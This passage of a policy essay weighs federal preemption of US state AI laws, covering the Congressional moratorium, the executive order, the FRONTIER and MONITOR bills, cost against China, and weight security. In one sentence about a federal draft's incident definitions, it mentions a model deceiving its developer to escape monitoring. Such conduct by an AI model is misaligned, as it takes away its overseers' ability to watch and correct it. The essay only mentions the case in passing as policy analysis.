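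### Why moving may not help

In many of the older disputes, the work could move elsewhere. Tom Maniatis cloned his rabbit gene in New York during Cambridge's moratorium, and the court that upheld the city's nerve agent ban noted that the Pentagon could use its own bases. But a law that applies to anyone who sells an AI model in California would still apply to a company that moved its offices to Texas. The company could stop selling in California, but it would give up an enormous market.

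A company might instead give Californians a different version of its model. This works for some rules, because the company can add a notice or a filter after training. A separate version would be much harder to offer under a rule about training.

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Automakers opposed national standards until New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering limits too. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but let California seek waivers. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry "could live with two standards" but not with more. A carmaker can fit different equipment to the cars it sends to California, but an AI developer that needed two separately trained models might have to pay for most of the training twice.

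The older cases therefore make workarounds look easier than they would be for a frontier AI developer. If a state did forbid a training method, the developer would have fewer ways to avoid the rule than Arthur D. Little or Harvard had. A duty to publish a report does not create the same problem, because the developer can write one report and sell the same model everywhere.

### How fast Washington can respond

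The first major attempt at preemption advanced quickly but failed. In May 2025 the House passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing nearly any law regulating AI. Supporters later cut the period to five years, added exceptions and tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. On November 20 Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, but that attempt did not become law either.

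Trump's executive order of December 2025 gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which he did on January 9, 2026. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, but Crossan and colleagues reported on March 27 that the list had not appeared. Under the order, states with laws on the list were to lose some broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline to consider a national disclosure standard would not start running until Commerce published the list.

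The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, also had 90 days to explain when its statute overrides state AI laws. On July 1, sixteen weeks after the deadline, it asked for public comment on a draft. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the draft treated a law like Colorado's as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. If a state kept enforcing its law, a court would have to decide who was right.

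The Colorado lawsuit brought faster results. Enforcement stopped less than five months after the order, but the state had agreed to the pause. A state that wanted to keep its law could have made the case last much longer, as Oakland and Idaho did.

Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. On July 23 they introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena reported in September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

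| Date | Federal step | What it meant for state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | No enforcement of nearly any AI law for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits, funding penalties and agency reviews | Justice Department had joined the Colorado suit |
| March 2026 | White House framework | A request that Congress preempt unduly burdensome laws | Not binding |
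| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development | Sponsors had turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Trahan had revised it |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Preemption of weaker state laws only | Pending |
| December 2026 | MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft | Stronger state laws stay in force | Pending |

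These dates support the premise that Congress is slow, since it had not passed a preemption statute more than eighteen months after the House vote. The 99–1 vote is poor evidence of slowness, though, because the Senate considered the moratorium and rejected it. Many senators evidently did not think state laws were doing enough damage to justify blocking them without putting federal rules in their place.

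Congress can act quickly when it sees damage. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that barred state labeling rules and replaced them with a much weaker federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that many state AI laws also have a waiting period before they take effect, which gives Congress time to step in.

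Vermont may be an unusually favorable example. Experts widely agreed that the food posed no extra risk, and about half the states were considering similar rules, so the industry had strong reasons to lobby. Experts agree much less about the risks of frontier AI. Bullock also thinks polarization has made it harder to pass any law. But despite the slow federal response, no company had to comply with Colorado's first law, the one the executive order named, because the state repealed it before it took effect.

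### What lost time would cost against China

Earlier defense technologies lasted for decades, so a month's delay was a small share of their useful lives. If a carrier is due to serve for 20 years after refueling and leaves the yard a month late, the fleet loses about 0.4 percent of that service. If a developer replaces its best AI model every six months, a month's delay removes a sixth of the time in which that model is the best available. This is the most important difference between AI and the older cases, and it favors the advocates of preemption. The calculation overstates the loss, however, because users still have the previous model while they wait.

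What matters more is whether the delays accumulate:

lead lost = delay per release × number of releases that each hold up the next

Suppose an American developer is 180 days ahead of its closest Chinese rival, and a report required by state law delays each release by ten days. If the company releases four models a year and cannot start one until it has released the last, it loses 40 days, or 22 percent of its lead, in a year. If its engineers train the next model while lawyers finish the report, each model comes out ten days late, but the delays don't add up. A law that governs only release would also let the company's own researchers use the model before it comes out. A limit on training or data centers could do much more damage, since it would delay the research itself.

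Advocates have not supplied real numbers for this calculation. The R Street Institute predicts that state rules will put the country behind China, but it does not estimate the present lead or how long the rules would delay American developers. In March 2025, the article in Bloomberg Government said that China was rapidly closing the gap, citing two Chinese AI systems, DeepSeek and Manus. The first state frontier law took effect nine months later, so state frontier laws were not helping Chinese companies catch up at that point.

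Thierer relies instead on Europe, where he believes detailed regulation devastated the digital economy. Europe is a fair warning that rules can accumulate over many years. But European companies also have less venture capital and must sell in many languages, so it is hard to say how much regulation weakened them. The European rules he criticizes are also much more burdensome than a duty to publish a safety plan.

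Federal review may already take longer than the state paperwork. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposal to require federal approval before each release would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If federal officials spend 30 days reviewing a model and the company finishes its California report in 20 of those days, California adds no delay. The same report could matter a great deal if the federal government stopped reviewing models.

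### Whether one federal rule would cost less

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied a century of federal decisions on subjects from aviation to food. They found that Congress has usually preempted state laws on new technology for one of three reasons: to keep conflicting rules from dividing a national industry, to stop one unusual state from setting policy for everyone, or to use federal expertise, especially on national security. The best time to preempt seems to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched.

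Food labeling followed that pattern. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own rules, and manufacturers began asking Congress for a single standard. Congress gave them one that states could enforce but not change, and made it strict, as the states' supporters wanted.

Fu and Phillips-Robins applied this history to AI in September 2025 and found little conflict to resolve. Only Colorado had a sweeping AI law. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest in model development, where companies serve a national market and the federal government was building unusual expertise. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers, so Congress has more to unify, although the three laws largely overlap.

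Bullock reaches a similar conclusion but puts more weight on how much state law Congress should displace at once. In 1978 Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left alone state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. Bullock thought a moratorium on nearly all AI laws was more like forbidding any state law about airplanes. It can take decades to learn where the boundary between state and federal authority should be. Americans began using electricity in their homes in the 1880s, but Congress didn't take over the regulation of interstate wholesale power until 1935, after courts had struck down states' attempts to regulate it.

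Bullock therefore recommends that Congress preempt only narrow kinds of state law, and only after it has decided on its own policy. For instance, if Congress protects whistleblowers at AI companies, it could preempt state laws on AI whistleblowers and leave state laws on self-driving cars in place. Bullock also recommends keeping any temporary preemption short. ChatGPT was not yet public three years before Bullock wrote, so what Congress knew when it passed even a three-year ban could be out of date before the ban expired. Bullock suggests that two years might be short enough.

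Both studies describe how Congress divided authority, but neither measures whether that division made the technology advance faster. Fu and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that Congress has not always been right. An advocate of preemption could also object that the country had time for fifty years of experiments with electricity because no rival was about to overtake it. Bullock accepts that learning from experience will let some harmful state laws take effect, and expects those laws to strengthen the case for preemption. Accepting that harm is reasonable if it amounts to a few months of paperwork, but much less so if it is a permanent loss of military advantage.

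A federal rule might not be lighter than the state rules it replaced. The June 2026 draft would have displaced California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In their place, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks or risk fines of up to $1 million a day. DLA Piper's *US Federal* noted that many other state laws would have survived, including those on commercial chatbots.

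The federal duties were broader in some respects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require anyone to have been harmed, whereas the state laws generally did. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk could also cover damage spread over several incidents. But the draft was narrower in that it exempted developers with less than $50 million in revenue and left out some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

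Critics thought the states would lose too much. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current minimum of state protection into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its broad preemption.

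The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of feedback, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The July version preempted only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. Trahan's November revision narrows it further and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast raised the problem of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Companies would still have to follow any stricter state rule, so this kind of preemption would not give OpenAI or R Street the single standard they wanted.

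The bills pending in December 2026 could slow developers much more than a disclosure law would. The FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would each let the federal government block a dangerous model. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that OpenAI once advocated licensing powerful models. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

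A single regulator can also become a bottleneck. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, which critics accuse of delaying innovation more than safety requires. A company that must report to fifty states can write one long report and release its model, but a company that needs approval from the only federal office able to grant it has to wait if that office has a backlog.

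Supporters of federal control have a good reply, which is more about judgment than cost. Another Lawfare article, about SB 1047, asked how state legislators without access to classified intelligence could weigh safety against damage to an industry the country needs. Thierer made the same point to Congress. Federal officials may know whether a rival has a similar model or whether the military urgently needs a particular one, and could make an exception. This is a strong reason for the federal government to decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release, but a weaker reason to stop California from asking for a report.

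Having no rule at all might be cheapest at first, but Supreme Court precedent limits Congress's power to create that situation. Bullock adds that if AI causes serious harm and states cannot respond, the public may demand heavier regulation than the industry would otherwise face.

The White House's version also would not have preempted the local rules most likely to delay AI research. Under the executive order, officials were not to propose preempting state laws on data centers, apart from general permitting reforms, and Crossan and colleagues report that the March framework would preserve zoning authority. A county could still refuse land for a data center even if Congress passed everything the White House requested.

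### Whether state rules can protect the lead

State rules might also help the United States stay ahead. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to train it. If Chinese hackers stole the weights of the best American model, the United States could lose a six-month lead in a day. A rule that made this kind of theft less likely could be worth a ten-day delay.

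The state frontier laws may do a little of this. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the main state bills that year would generally have required large developers to publish their risk management plans and an explanation of their security measures. A company that has to describe its security in public may be embarrassed into improving it, and the state could penalize one that published nothing. The sponsors of the June federal draft evidently saw some value in this, since their frameworks also had to cover how a developer protects unreleased weights.

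The evidence for this benefit is thin. No published case shows that a state law stopped a theft or led a company to spend more on security. Companies already have strong reasons to guard a product that cost so much to make. A careless report could help an attacker, although California makes allowances to protect trade secrets and national security. Comparing companies' security spending before and after January 2026 would help test for the benefit, but a company that tightened its security that year may have been responding to a new threat.

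In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defense posed an obvious new threat. Bullock writes that Trump administration officials then changed their approach remarkably, after months of dismissing national security risks from AI while trying to preempt state safety laws. In early June the president signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Hashim and colleagues reported that by December a White House task force had told developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. Illinois had already written outside audits into law.
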